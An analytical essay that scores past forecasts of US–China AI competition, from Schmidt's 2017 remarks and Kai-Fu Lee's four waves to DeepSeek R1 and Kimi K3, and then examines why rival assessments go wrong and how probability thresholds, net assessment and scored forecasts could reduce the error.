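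### Eric Schmidt and China's plan

The most famous of these forecasts was a summary of China's own plan. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented this as his own prediction, but the transcript in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017) shows that he told the audience he was summarising the plan.

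His summary also went further than the plan, which aimed for some Chinese technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025. The 2030 goal was for China to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation, according to Stanford HAI.

Schmidt gave his own forecast later in the session, when asked about the next five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue but that China would catch up very quickly, so that in five years "we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly". Five years later, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. No Chinese company had anything comparable, but China had matched the US in highly cited AI papers. Schmidt's forecast was wrong about language models but right about research, though he hedged it so much that we can't conclude much from either result.

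The dates in his summary can be checked the same way. In a June 2023 interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding said that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in mid-2020. So China had not caught up in language models by 2020.

Sources disagree on whether China was better by 2025. Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early that year. Its best-known example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which CIW describes as coming within 0.4% of the leading American model in February 2025, which is close but not ahead. On Epoch AI's index, no Chinese model led at any time in 2025.

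### Kai-Fu Lee's four kinds of AI

Kai-Fu Lee, who used to run Google's business in China and now invests in Chinese start-ups, made more detailed forecasts in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He divided AI applications into four "waves", which he also described in Fortune (2018), and estimated how American and Chinese capabilities would compare in each after five years. The table gives China's share of the two countries' combined capabilities.

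| Type of AI | What it covers | China's share in 2018 | Forecast for about 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Recommending products and content online | 50% | 60% |
| Business | Finding patterns in a company's own data | 10% | 30% |
| Perception | Recognising faces, speech and surroundings | 60% | 80% |
| Autonomous | Self-driving cars, drones and robots | 10% | 50% |

These shares are Lee's judgement of relative capability, so they can't be checked directly. Autonomous AI comes closest to being checkable, because self-driving taxi rides can be counted. Virtual Uncle, a blog summarising Stanford HAI's 2026 report, gives 450,000 rides a week for the American company Waymo and 11 million in a year for Apollo Go, a Chinese service. Waymo would have given about 23 million rides in a year at that pace, but it was still growing, so its actual total was lower. The balance is much nearer to Lee's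 even split than to the 90–10 he saw in 2018, though these figures are from two years after his target date and leave out other operators. China also accounted for 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, as CIW notes, but most factory robots use little AI.

Lee's prediction about business AI is harder to judge. China's leading developers earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so the balance in model sales is still roughly where Lee put it in 2018. But Lee was thinking of software that analyzes a bank's loans or a factory's machines, and nobody has measured each country's share of that market.

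A bigger problem is that Lee's four types of AI leave out chatbots and the general-purpose models behind them. He argued that researchers had already made the main discoveries and that the contest was now about applying them, which would favour China because it had more data and more competitive entrepreneurs. Major discoveries continued, and American companies made most of the ones that led to today's frontier models.

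### Highly cited papers

The most precise early forecast came from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation. In 2019 Cady and Etzioni, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, analysed more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018. They worked as follows:

1. They ranked each year's papers by number of citations.
2. They counted how many of the top 50%, top 10% and top 1% had an author at an American or a Chinese institution.
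3. They fitted a straight line to each country's share over the latest five years.
4. They extended the lines to the point where they crossed.

In 2018 the United States had 29% of the most-cited 10% of AI papers and China had 26.5%. If trends continued, China would pass the United States in the top 50% in 2019, the top 10% in early 2020 and the top 1% in 2025.

The forecast for the top 10% was about right. Poleg uses OpenAlex data in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* to show that China had passed the United States by 2022. China may have done so a little later than Cady and Etzioni expected, since CSET cites a May 2021 follow-up, co-written by Etzioni, titled "China is closing in on the US in AI research". The two analyses also use different databases, which could shift the date by a year or so.

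It is too early to judge the forecast for the top 1%, because papers from 2025 are still collecting citations. The closest evidence is Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, on which the United States leads China by 46 to 41. That list is far more selective than the top 1%, which would be about 2,600 AI papers that year. Cady and Etzioni counted Hong Kong institutions as Chinese, and by that count China may already have passed the United States in 2024, a year earlier than forecast.

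The method worked partly because the gap in the top 10% was only 2.5 percentage points and citation shares change slowly. Extending a straight line would have been much less useful for predicting ChatGPT.

### Warnings in 2020 and 2021

*Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (Allison and Schmidt, 2020) used the Allen Institute's projection to make a broader claim. It repeated the projected dates but left out the condition that trends continue. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Schmidt wrote the paper "to sound an alarm". They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" that was on course to overtake the United States within a decade in applying AI.

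That decade ends in 2030, but two of Allison and Schmidt's indicators have since reversed. They reported that Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018, and American start-ups 40 percent. In 2025 American AI companies raised many times as much private money as Chinese ones. They also noted that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States 116. Supercomputer counts turned out to be a poor measure of AI compute, most of which has gone to the United States since 2022.

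Some of their forecasts have held up well. They expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for ten years, and it still leads six years later. They also predicted that China would have the advantage if the decade was mainly about applying existing methods, and that the United States would have it if progress came from breakthroughs. Language models were a breakthrough, and American companies have led in them. This forecast was better than the headline claim, though it gave no way to know in 2020 which kind of decade to expect.

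In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and Schmidt chaired, gave a similar warning. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* says that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader "in the next decade if current trends do not change". *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, by Schmidt and Work, calls China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. Axios reported the warning under the headline *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), which uses "dominate" instead of "surpass".

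Even in 2031, nobody will be able to say clearly whether this forecast was right, because the trends it depended on changed. The US government began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and private investment in American AI rose sharply after ChatGPT. The commission had recommended $40 billion of federal spending on AI research, so its leaders could say that the country heeded the warning. But companies paid for the frontier models, mostly for commercial reasons, and the warning probably explains little of that spending.

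Companies made conditional forecasts too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warned the Senate in 2018 that American companies would lose ground to Chinese ones if the law held back technologies such as facial recognition. Chinese companies did lead in facial recognition, but they already led when he said it, and Chinese teams took the top five places in an international competition that year.

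Nicolas Chaillan, the Pentagon's first chief software officer, resigned in protest at the slow pace of change in the American military. He told the Financial Times in October 2021 that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal", according to BusinessLIVE's *China heading for global dominance in key emerging technologies* (2021). The first claim can't be checked until 2036 at the earliest. The second was about the present and was wrong for frontier models, in which the United States led then and still leads.

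Chaillan never said how he would measure defeat, and much of his complaint was about the American government. DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) reports that he described cyber defences in some departments as "kindergarten level". Four days after the interview, The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021) rejected his claim. That judgement has held up better, but it also gave no measure of who was winning.

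These warnings are less independent than they look. Schmidt gave the 2017 talk, co-wrote the 2020 essay and chaired the 2021 commission. The essay also relied on Lee's book and the Allen Institute's projection.

### Forecasts that China would stay years behind

Other people thought the alarm was exaggerated. In *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (June 2020), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey compared it with the fear of Japan in the 1980s. He recalled that in 1988 a group of American computer scientists had looked at new Japanese computers and concluded that the United States no longer had a wide lead.

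The best-known sceptical forecast is from June 2023. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, wrote that China's language models were "years, not months" behind. Chinese researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years. They gave several reasons:

- Chinese developers mostly reproduced and adjusted research published abroad.
- They depended on American chips. Of the Chinese language models whose chips the three could identify, 17 used Nvidia's and three used Chinese ones.
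- Censorship rules forced companies to make their chatbots cautious.
- Some celebrated Chinese models were less impressive than they seemed. WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count.

GPT-4 was the best American model in June 2023. Chinese developers matched it in May 2024, 14 months after its release. If the gap had been two or three years, they would have matched it in 2025 or 2026.

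The three erred partly because they were judging from an earlier generation of models. Ding's estimate that same month of 18–24 months for GPT-3 was shorter than the essay's figure and fit the past well. But the wait was shrinking, and for GPT-4 it was 14 months.

The essay's main conclusion has held up better than the number it gave. It argued that Congress could regulate AI without handing the lead to China, because China was not about to surge ahead. More than three years later, China hasn't taken the lead in frontier models. The essay also cited the bomber and missile gaps as a warning against overestimating a rival. The warning was fair, though American forecasts in the 1960s underestimated Soviet missile forces.

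That month, Ding also expected the Chinese government to soften its draft rules on generative AI, and it did so a few weeks later. He thought censorship might lead Chinese companies to build tools for businesses instead of public chatbots, but ByteDance's chatbot Doubao now has hundreds of millions of users.

Estimates that the United States led China by two years or more were still common in the spring of 2024. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April that China was about two years behind. In May, the month a Chinese model passed GPT-4, Schmidt said that America was probably two or three years ahead. He had spent several years warning that China might overtake the United States.

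### DeepSeek R1 as a test

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 without publishing the method behind it. If the American lead had been two years, a Chinese equivalent would have arrived in late 2026. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the preview and less than two months after the full version of o1. It published the model's weights and explained how it had trained it. The release surprised investors as well as forecasters, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

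R1 and o1 had very similar scores. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* gives R1 79.8% and o1 79.2% on a 30-question mathematics competition, a difference of less than a fifth of one question. R1 also led by 97.3% to 96.4% on another set of mathematics problems and by 49.2% to 48.9% on a software benchmark. o1 did better on other tests.

The result is less dramatic on Epoch AI's broader index, where R1 scored below o1 and the first Chinese model to match o1 was Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, 7.2 months after o1's full release. Even so, China caught up more than a year sooner than a two-year lead would have implied.

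R1 is much weaker evidence for predictions that China would take the lead. It matched a model that already existed, and OpenAI released the stronger o3 three months later. Chinese companies needed 9.4 months to match o3.

One forecast did get this episode right. In October 2024, investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicted that an open alternative to o1 would beat it on a range of reasoning benchmarks. R1 did so within about three months. The prediction worked because it named a model to beat and a kind of test, and did not depend on who would be ahead overall.

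### Did a Chinese lab top a leaderboard?

In October 2025, the next year's edition, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), included a simpler prediction: "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard." The State of AI Report's page on the prediction later set a stricter test, requiring first place on a major ranking of general ability, such as those of Arena or Artificial Analysis, and not just on a narrow kind of task.

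In October 2026, Benaich graded the prediction as correct in *State of AI Report 2026* because a Chinese lab had topped "a major task leaderboard". He was probably referring to Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 beat every American model in July on Arena's ranking for building the visible part of websites, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). The prediction was correct as originally worded but fails the stricter test, because Kimi K3 only reached third place on Artificial Analysis' index. In the same report, Benaich described the frontier as a race between three American companies.

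Kimi K3 also prompted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, to write that the usual lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks", as Shen reports. His claim was nearly right on Artificial Analysis' index, where the model was about a month and a half behind, but wrong on Epoch AI's, where the lag was four to six months.

### How the forecasts scored

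The table leaves out forecasts that had no measure at all, such as Frey's. The outcomes are those of late 2026.

| Claim | Date | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China level by 2020 (Schmidt's summary of the plan) | 2017 | Language models | Wrong: 1.5–2 years behind on GPT-3 |
| China better by 2025 (same summary) | 2017 | Frontier models | Wrong, though R1 came within 0.4% on one ranking |
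| China possibly level in five years (Schmidt) | 2017 | Papers; language models | Right for papers, wrong for models |
| Autonomous AI evenly split by about 2023 (Lee) | 2018 | Driverless taxi rides | Roughly right by 2025 |
| China first in the top 10% of papers in 2020 (Cady and Etzioni) | 2019 | Citations | Right by 2022 at the latest |
| China first in the top 1% of papers by 2025 (Cady and Etzioni) | 2019 | Citations | Too early to say; close |
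| China overtakes in applying AI within a decade (Allison and Schmidt) | 2020 | None given | Not due until 2030 |
| China may surpass the US within a decade if trends continue (the commission) | 2021 | None given | Cannot be scored: trends changed |
| The race is already over (Chaillan) | 2021 | None given | Wrong for frontier models |
| China years behind, not months (Toner, Xiao and Ding) | 2023 | Time to match GPT-4 | Wrong: 14 months |
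| US two or three years ahead (Schmidt) | 2024 | Time to match o1 | Wrong: about 4 to 7 months |
| Open model beats o1 (State of AI) | 2024 | Reasoning benchmarks | Right on several; later on Epoch AI's index |
| Chinese lab tops a leaderboard (State of AI) | 2025 | Arena, Artificial Analysis | Right for one task, wrong overall |
| Gap down to weeks (Fedasiuk) | 2026 | Overall indices | Nearly right on one, wrong on another |

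Neither camp clearly did better. The sceptics were right that the United States would still have the best models, but they overestimated its lead by more than the other camp underestimated it. China has usually lagged by about seven months, so a forecast that the countries would be level in 2025 was wrong by about that much, while a forecast of a two- or three-year lag was wrong by about 17 to 29 months. Predictions of Chinese success in research held up well, but people who expected that success to produce the leading models soon were wrong.

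The table lists famous forecasts, so it can't show how often such forecasts are right in general. The annual State of AI Report has a fuller record. Its staff graded 59 predictions it made between 2018 and 2024, and counted 31 as correct, 8 as partly correct and 20 as wrong. The success rate was 63% for research and 38% for geopolitics. The true rates could be lower, because the staff graded their own predictions and the leaderboard prediction suggests that they may grade generously.

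### Forecasts still running

Most current forecasters expect the gap to widen, because American rules now limit Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American developers are trying to stop distillation. Ahmed wrote in November 2026 that Chinese models "may" fall "up to" nine months behind. That prediction can hardly be wrong, because a lag of three months would also fit it. Even a lag of nine months would be only two or three months longer than the current one.

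An increase that small would be hard to attribute to chips, because the lag on Epoch AI's index grew by more than five months between July 2025 and January 2026, well before the new rule. An average lag of nine months or more over all of 2027, compared with seven since 2023, would be much better evidence that the rule is working than a nine-month lag on a single day, although people will probably say it is working in either case.

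The forecast by the blogger scaling01 that a Chinese model will reach 161 on Epoch AI's index in about March 2027 is easier to score. If no Chinese model has reached that score by the end of June, when the forecast's range ends, Chinese progress will have slowed from its earlier trend. The comparison should use scaling01's version of the index.

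## Why do these judgements go wrong, and what reduces the error?

Some analysts misjudge a rival because they misread the evidence, and others because they benefit from a particular conclusion. These causes need separate checks, because a lobbyist can be right where an analyst with no stake is badly wrong.

### Errors in reading the evidence

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do, misled American analysts about Soviet bombers. Soviet leaders seem to have made a similar mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, and his administration destroyed the weapons. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they broke the treaty and built the largest biological weapons programme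 in history.

Many people in Washington assume that because leading American companies are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), China is too. Transformer points out that China's AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI and that the government hasn't pooled the country's compute, which a state-led effort would require. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The "yet" matters because a rival's aims can change.

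A second error is to mistake plans and boasts for achievements. Newspapers reported Eric Schmidt's 2017 timetable as a forecast, but it came from a Chinese government plan. Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" when the Soviet Union had hardly any ICBMs. A rival's leaders may exaggerate to deter an attack or impress their own public, so their statements are weak evidence of what their country has.

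People also mistake inputs for results. German scientists were the first to split the uranium atom, and physicists who had fled to Britain and America feared that Germany would build the first atomic bomb. Germany did lead in the science, but in 1942 its leaders decided against a large bomb programme. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

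Data may be the input to AI that people most often overrate. Kai-Fu Lee expected China's data to give it an advantage. Qian replies that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so Chinese and American laboratories train largely on the same Western internet. She also cites an estimate that pretraining, the stage that uses the most raw text, fell from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. The 1.1% figure excludes text on closed platforms such as WeChat, whose owner could train on it. But if pretraining uses so little of the compute, extra raw text probably helps less than it did when Lee was writing.

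People can also misjudge a whole country from a single striking example. Commentators cite Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, as signs of a brain drain because both returned from the United States, but most of their peers stayed there. Qian adds that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. But these figures also measure inputs. A low headcount is not clear evidence of weakness, because a company that stays within months of the frontier with a twentieth of the staff may be unusually productive.

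### Who gains from an alarm, and who gains from calm?

In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website run by opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

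*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies argue that accepting weaker safety and privacy rules for a time will secure a lasting lead. The argument seems to persuade legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that industry witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 linked unrestricted development with American values, and that some senators then took up the idea.

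Military suppliers have a similar interest. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. He may have been counting only government money, because private investment is far higher in the United States. Scale won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but ChatGPT appeared in between, so we can't attribute the whole increase to lobbying.

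Alarm is also useful in election campaigns. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and the evidence for it collapsed during his first year as president. Before the 2026 midterms, a group launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Commercial interest doesn't always favour the same policy. Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by exporting its technology. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, wants tighter export controls. Both cite the rivalry with China in support.

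Other people gain from playing a rival down, such as officials who want credit for a lead. In clips that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "trailing substantially", while the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that the United States "cannot lose" the AI arms race. Both statements can be true, but Bessent's makes the government look successful and Burgum's makes its policies look urgent. In 1965, when Robert McNamara said that the Soviet Union had stopped trying to compete in missile numbers, he was also resisting requests for more American missiles.

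Critics of the race story have interests too. People who want AI development to slow down can make their case more easily if China is far behind, and Qian's article argues against using China as a reason not to regulate. Transformer's main funder is a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic. Some of the criticism also comes from the same few people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the race for global dominance largely a fiction, and he also co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's article.

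Someone's interest in making a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false. American chipmakers had a great deal to gain in the 1980s from warning about Japan, and they really were losing the memory chip market.

### Why does the alarm persist?

Qian's argument concerns a worry that better measurements have failed to settle. It goes like this:

1. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet Americans keep saying that China is catching up or about to win.
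2. They support this with a bundle of other claims, which Qian calls "but China". Three are about what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about what comes out (commercial success, use of open-weight models and diffusion).
3. Many of these claims are inaccurate, and many have little bearing on whether China could overtake at the frontier while American companies slowed down.
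4. The belief therefore rests mainly on anxiety, which leads people to pick out evidence that fits their fear.
5. Nobody says how large a lead would be enough, so "get ahead first" can serve as a reason against regulation indefinitely.

Derek Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that people in the AI industry told him America can't slow down because China won't, often just after saying they were not China experts.

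Step 4 is the hardest to check because Qian relies on conversations in Washington and the general direction of policy. A survey might find that officials have better reasons than she credits them with. Some may care about trade or military power, for which diffusion matters a great deal. Her conclusion that these claims don't matter applies to the decision about whether to slow down.

Step 5 is stronger because anyone who wants a slowdown could work out the lead it requires. Suppose China is seven months behind and keeps its present pace, and American officials want to keep a lead of at least two months. They could pause completely for five months, or go at half speed for ten, since each month at half speed uses up half a month of lead. A year at half speed would require a lead of eight months. These numbers would change if Chinese progress slowed along with American progress, as it might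 if Chinese companies depend on distillation. An official who says only that the lead should be larger hasn't given a number that others can dispute.

### Can talk of a race cause one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI as a race. They warn that the description can help bring about a race, along with pressure to neglect safety and a higher risk of conflict. If one government announces that it is racing, officials in a rival country have to plan for an opponent that is trying to dominate them. Their preparations then look like proof that the first government was right.

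There is some evidence of this in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to make their case. *Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (who did not write the "but China" article), argues that the language of a race is changing how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand their relationship.

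In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race", because other companies would develop the same models if he stopped. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* connects his hostility to Anthropic with its chief executive's harsh language about the Chinese system. Liu's post drew sympathetic coverage, including from a state-owned newspaper, but he was writing about competition between companies, which would exist even without speeches in Washington.

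Words are probably not the main cause. American fears began with a Chinese government plan, and export controls and investment have surely affected Chinese decisions more than slogans have. The warning is most persuasive about safety. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) points out that armed forces may cut corners on testing because they believe they are in a race, even if that belief is exaggerated.

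### When is it right to act on an alarm?

People who take the alarm seriously reply that missing a real Chinese lead could do far more harm than responding to an imaginary one. Some believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world, in which case waiting for proof would be reckless.

We can make this reply exact. Let p be the probability that the rival really is ahead, or soon will be. F is the cost of a false alarm, meaning the cost of responding when there was no need. M is the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss from failing to respond when there was. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Responding is better when:

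p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the loss from a miss is nine times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The table gives the losses as multiples of F.

| Probability that the alarm is true | Expected cost of responding | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Equal |
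| 20% | 0.80 | 1.80 | Respond |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4.50 | Respond |

A government that follows this rule when the probability is 20% will be responding to a false alarm four times out of five, and will still be right to respond. Its decision to act is therefore not evidence that the alarm is true. If officials announce a large programme because China "may" be ahead, journalists shouldn't cite the programme as evidence that China is ahead. Officials should state the probability separately from the policy, so that people can accept one and dispute the other.

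The atomic bomb is a good example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small probability justified a response, though Germany turned out to have no serious programme. *Are you really in a race?* describes the downsides of that response. The American project took 0.4% of national income in its most expensive year, and it may also have brought nuclear weapons into the world a decade early. Their early arrival belongs in F, and it is a much larger harm than the spending. The probability of a German bomb also fell, because by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project, but it continued.

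The 10% threshold depends on F and M, which are as open to dispute as p. M should include only the losses that a response would prevent. If a response would prevent a third of the losses, M falls from nine times F to three times, and the threshold rises to 25%. If the response provokes the rival or leads companies to neglect safety, F is larger than the money spent. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with humanity losing control of AI. Someone who thinks a false alarm would be as bad as a miss should act only if p is above 50%.

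Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, has argued that faster development could make relations between states more stable, which would lower F. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents a debate over whether the race itself or the uncertain period before anyone has AGI is more dangerous.

The rule can also produce the race that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about. Suppose Washington and Beijing will each sprint towards AGI if they see more than a 10% chance that the other is secretly doing so, and each puts that chance at 15%. Both start to sprint, each for a sound reason, and both fears come true. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two governments may disagree widely about who is stronger, and could even go to war because each expects to win.

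At a 20% probability that the country is falling behind, the government's best option in this situation without more evidence is to respond, at an expected cost of 0.8 × F, or 80% of the cost of a false alarm. Learning the truth first would avoid that cost, so better information is worth up to that amount.

### Net assessment

From 1973 to 2015, Andrew Marshall ran the small Office of Net Assessment, which handled this kind of question for the Pentagon. His net assessments compared two rivals over many years in a particular contest, such as a land war in central Europe. They covered training, doctrine and organisation as well as weapons. They also examined how the rival itself judged the balance, which directly counters mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. Marshall aimed to diagnose each contest and mostly left recommendations to others.

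An analyst doing a net assessment of AI might compare how well each country's forces could find and strike ships near Taiwan while the other side jammed their networks. The quality of each country's models would be one factor, alongside sensors, troop training and officers' freedom to act.

The evidence that the method works is encouraging, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Marshall's doubts about the CIA's figures for the Soviet economy held up well. Writing for CNAS (2025), Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the office, credits it with anticipating China's military challenge decades ahead. But many of the office's studies were highly classified, and some went to only one or two readers, according to The New York Times (2025), so outsiders hear about the successes that former staff choose to mention. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly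 $20 million, about 1% of what the Pentagon requested for AI in 2024. *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (Lubin, 2025) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley considered the office wasteful.

On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. His memo reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon also promised a plan to rebuild the office in line with the department's priorities (Small Wars Journal, 2025). *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the closure would weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and make miscalculation more likely.

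Hegseth restored the office that October with a lower rank and a smaller budget. In April 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) still listed Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions", probably because the director's old post no longer exists. If the office has to match its work to the department's current priorities, it may find it harder to tell leaders that those priorities are wrong.

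### Rival teams

A second group of analysts can challenge the first, but rival teams have a mixed record. Team B made some sound technical criticisms, yet the members of its panel on Soviet aims all held similar views and pushed forecasts in the wrong direction. Disagreement also helps only if decision-makers pay attention to it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the Army and Navy gave lower and more accurate forecasts than the Air Force during the missile gap, but officials sidelined them.

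A better design would use two teams, one looking for signs that the rival is stronger than the official view holds and the other for signs that it is weaker. Both would have to make forecasts that someone later checks. In AI, organisations with different interests already do part of this when they test the same models.

### Benchmarks fixed in advance

CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 before seeing any results. The best evidence for choosing measures in advance comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large US government-funded trials of heart treatments. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only two did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but its size suggests that many treatments had looked better than they were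 because researchers were free to choose their measures afterwards.

Even a tester who honestly commits to a set of benchmarks in advance could choose nine that all favour one country. The tester therefore also needs to give reasons for the choice that outsiders can examine.

### Probabilities that someone later scores

People can agree on words such as "may" and "could" while disagreeing about the odds. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to produce it, meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If the threshold for acting had been 50%, some of them would have acted on the estimate and others would have waited.

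Forecasts given as probabilities can be scored. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so a lower score is better. If an analyst gives a 30% chance that a Chinese model will lead a named index by a certain date, and it does, the score is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49. If it doesn't, the score is 0.09. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an analyst who averages above 0.25 over many questions is adding nothing.

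The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political and economic forecasts by 284 experts over about two decades and found that simple extrapolation was more accurate on average. In later forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, less than an hour of training in probability improved volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10%. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious.

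Scoring forecasts works best with many questions that resolve soon. It is little help in judging a single forecast for 2035, but an analyst's record of predicting the next year's models is some guide to how far to trust their longer forecast.

### Saying beforehand what would change your mind

The Air Force explained away the missing Soviet missile sites by saying that analysts had looked in the wrong places. Analysts can guard against explaining away missing evidence by writing down, before they look, what they expect to find if they are right and what they expect to find if they are wrong.

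Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the Chinese government is running a secret sprint to AGI. She expects visible signs of the government pooling companies' chips to appear 60% of the time if there is a sprint and 7.5% of the time if there isn't. If she finds such signs, the probability of a sprint rises to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.0675), or 47%. If she searches properly and finds none, it falls to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.8325), or about 5%. If her threshold for recommending a response is 10%, she should recommend one in the first case and waiting in the second. If she had chosen the percentages after the search, she could have made either result support her original view.
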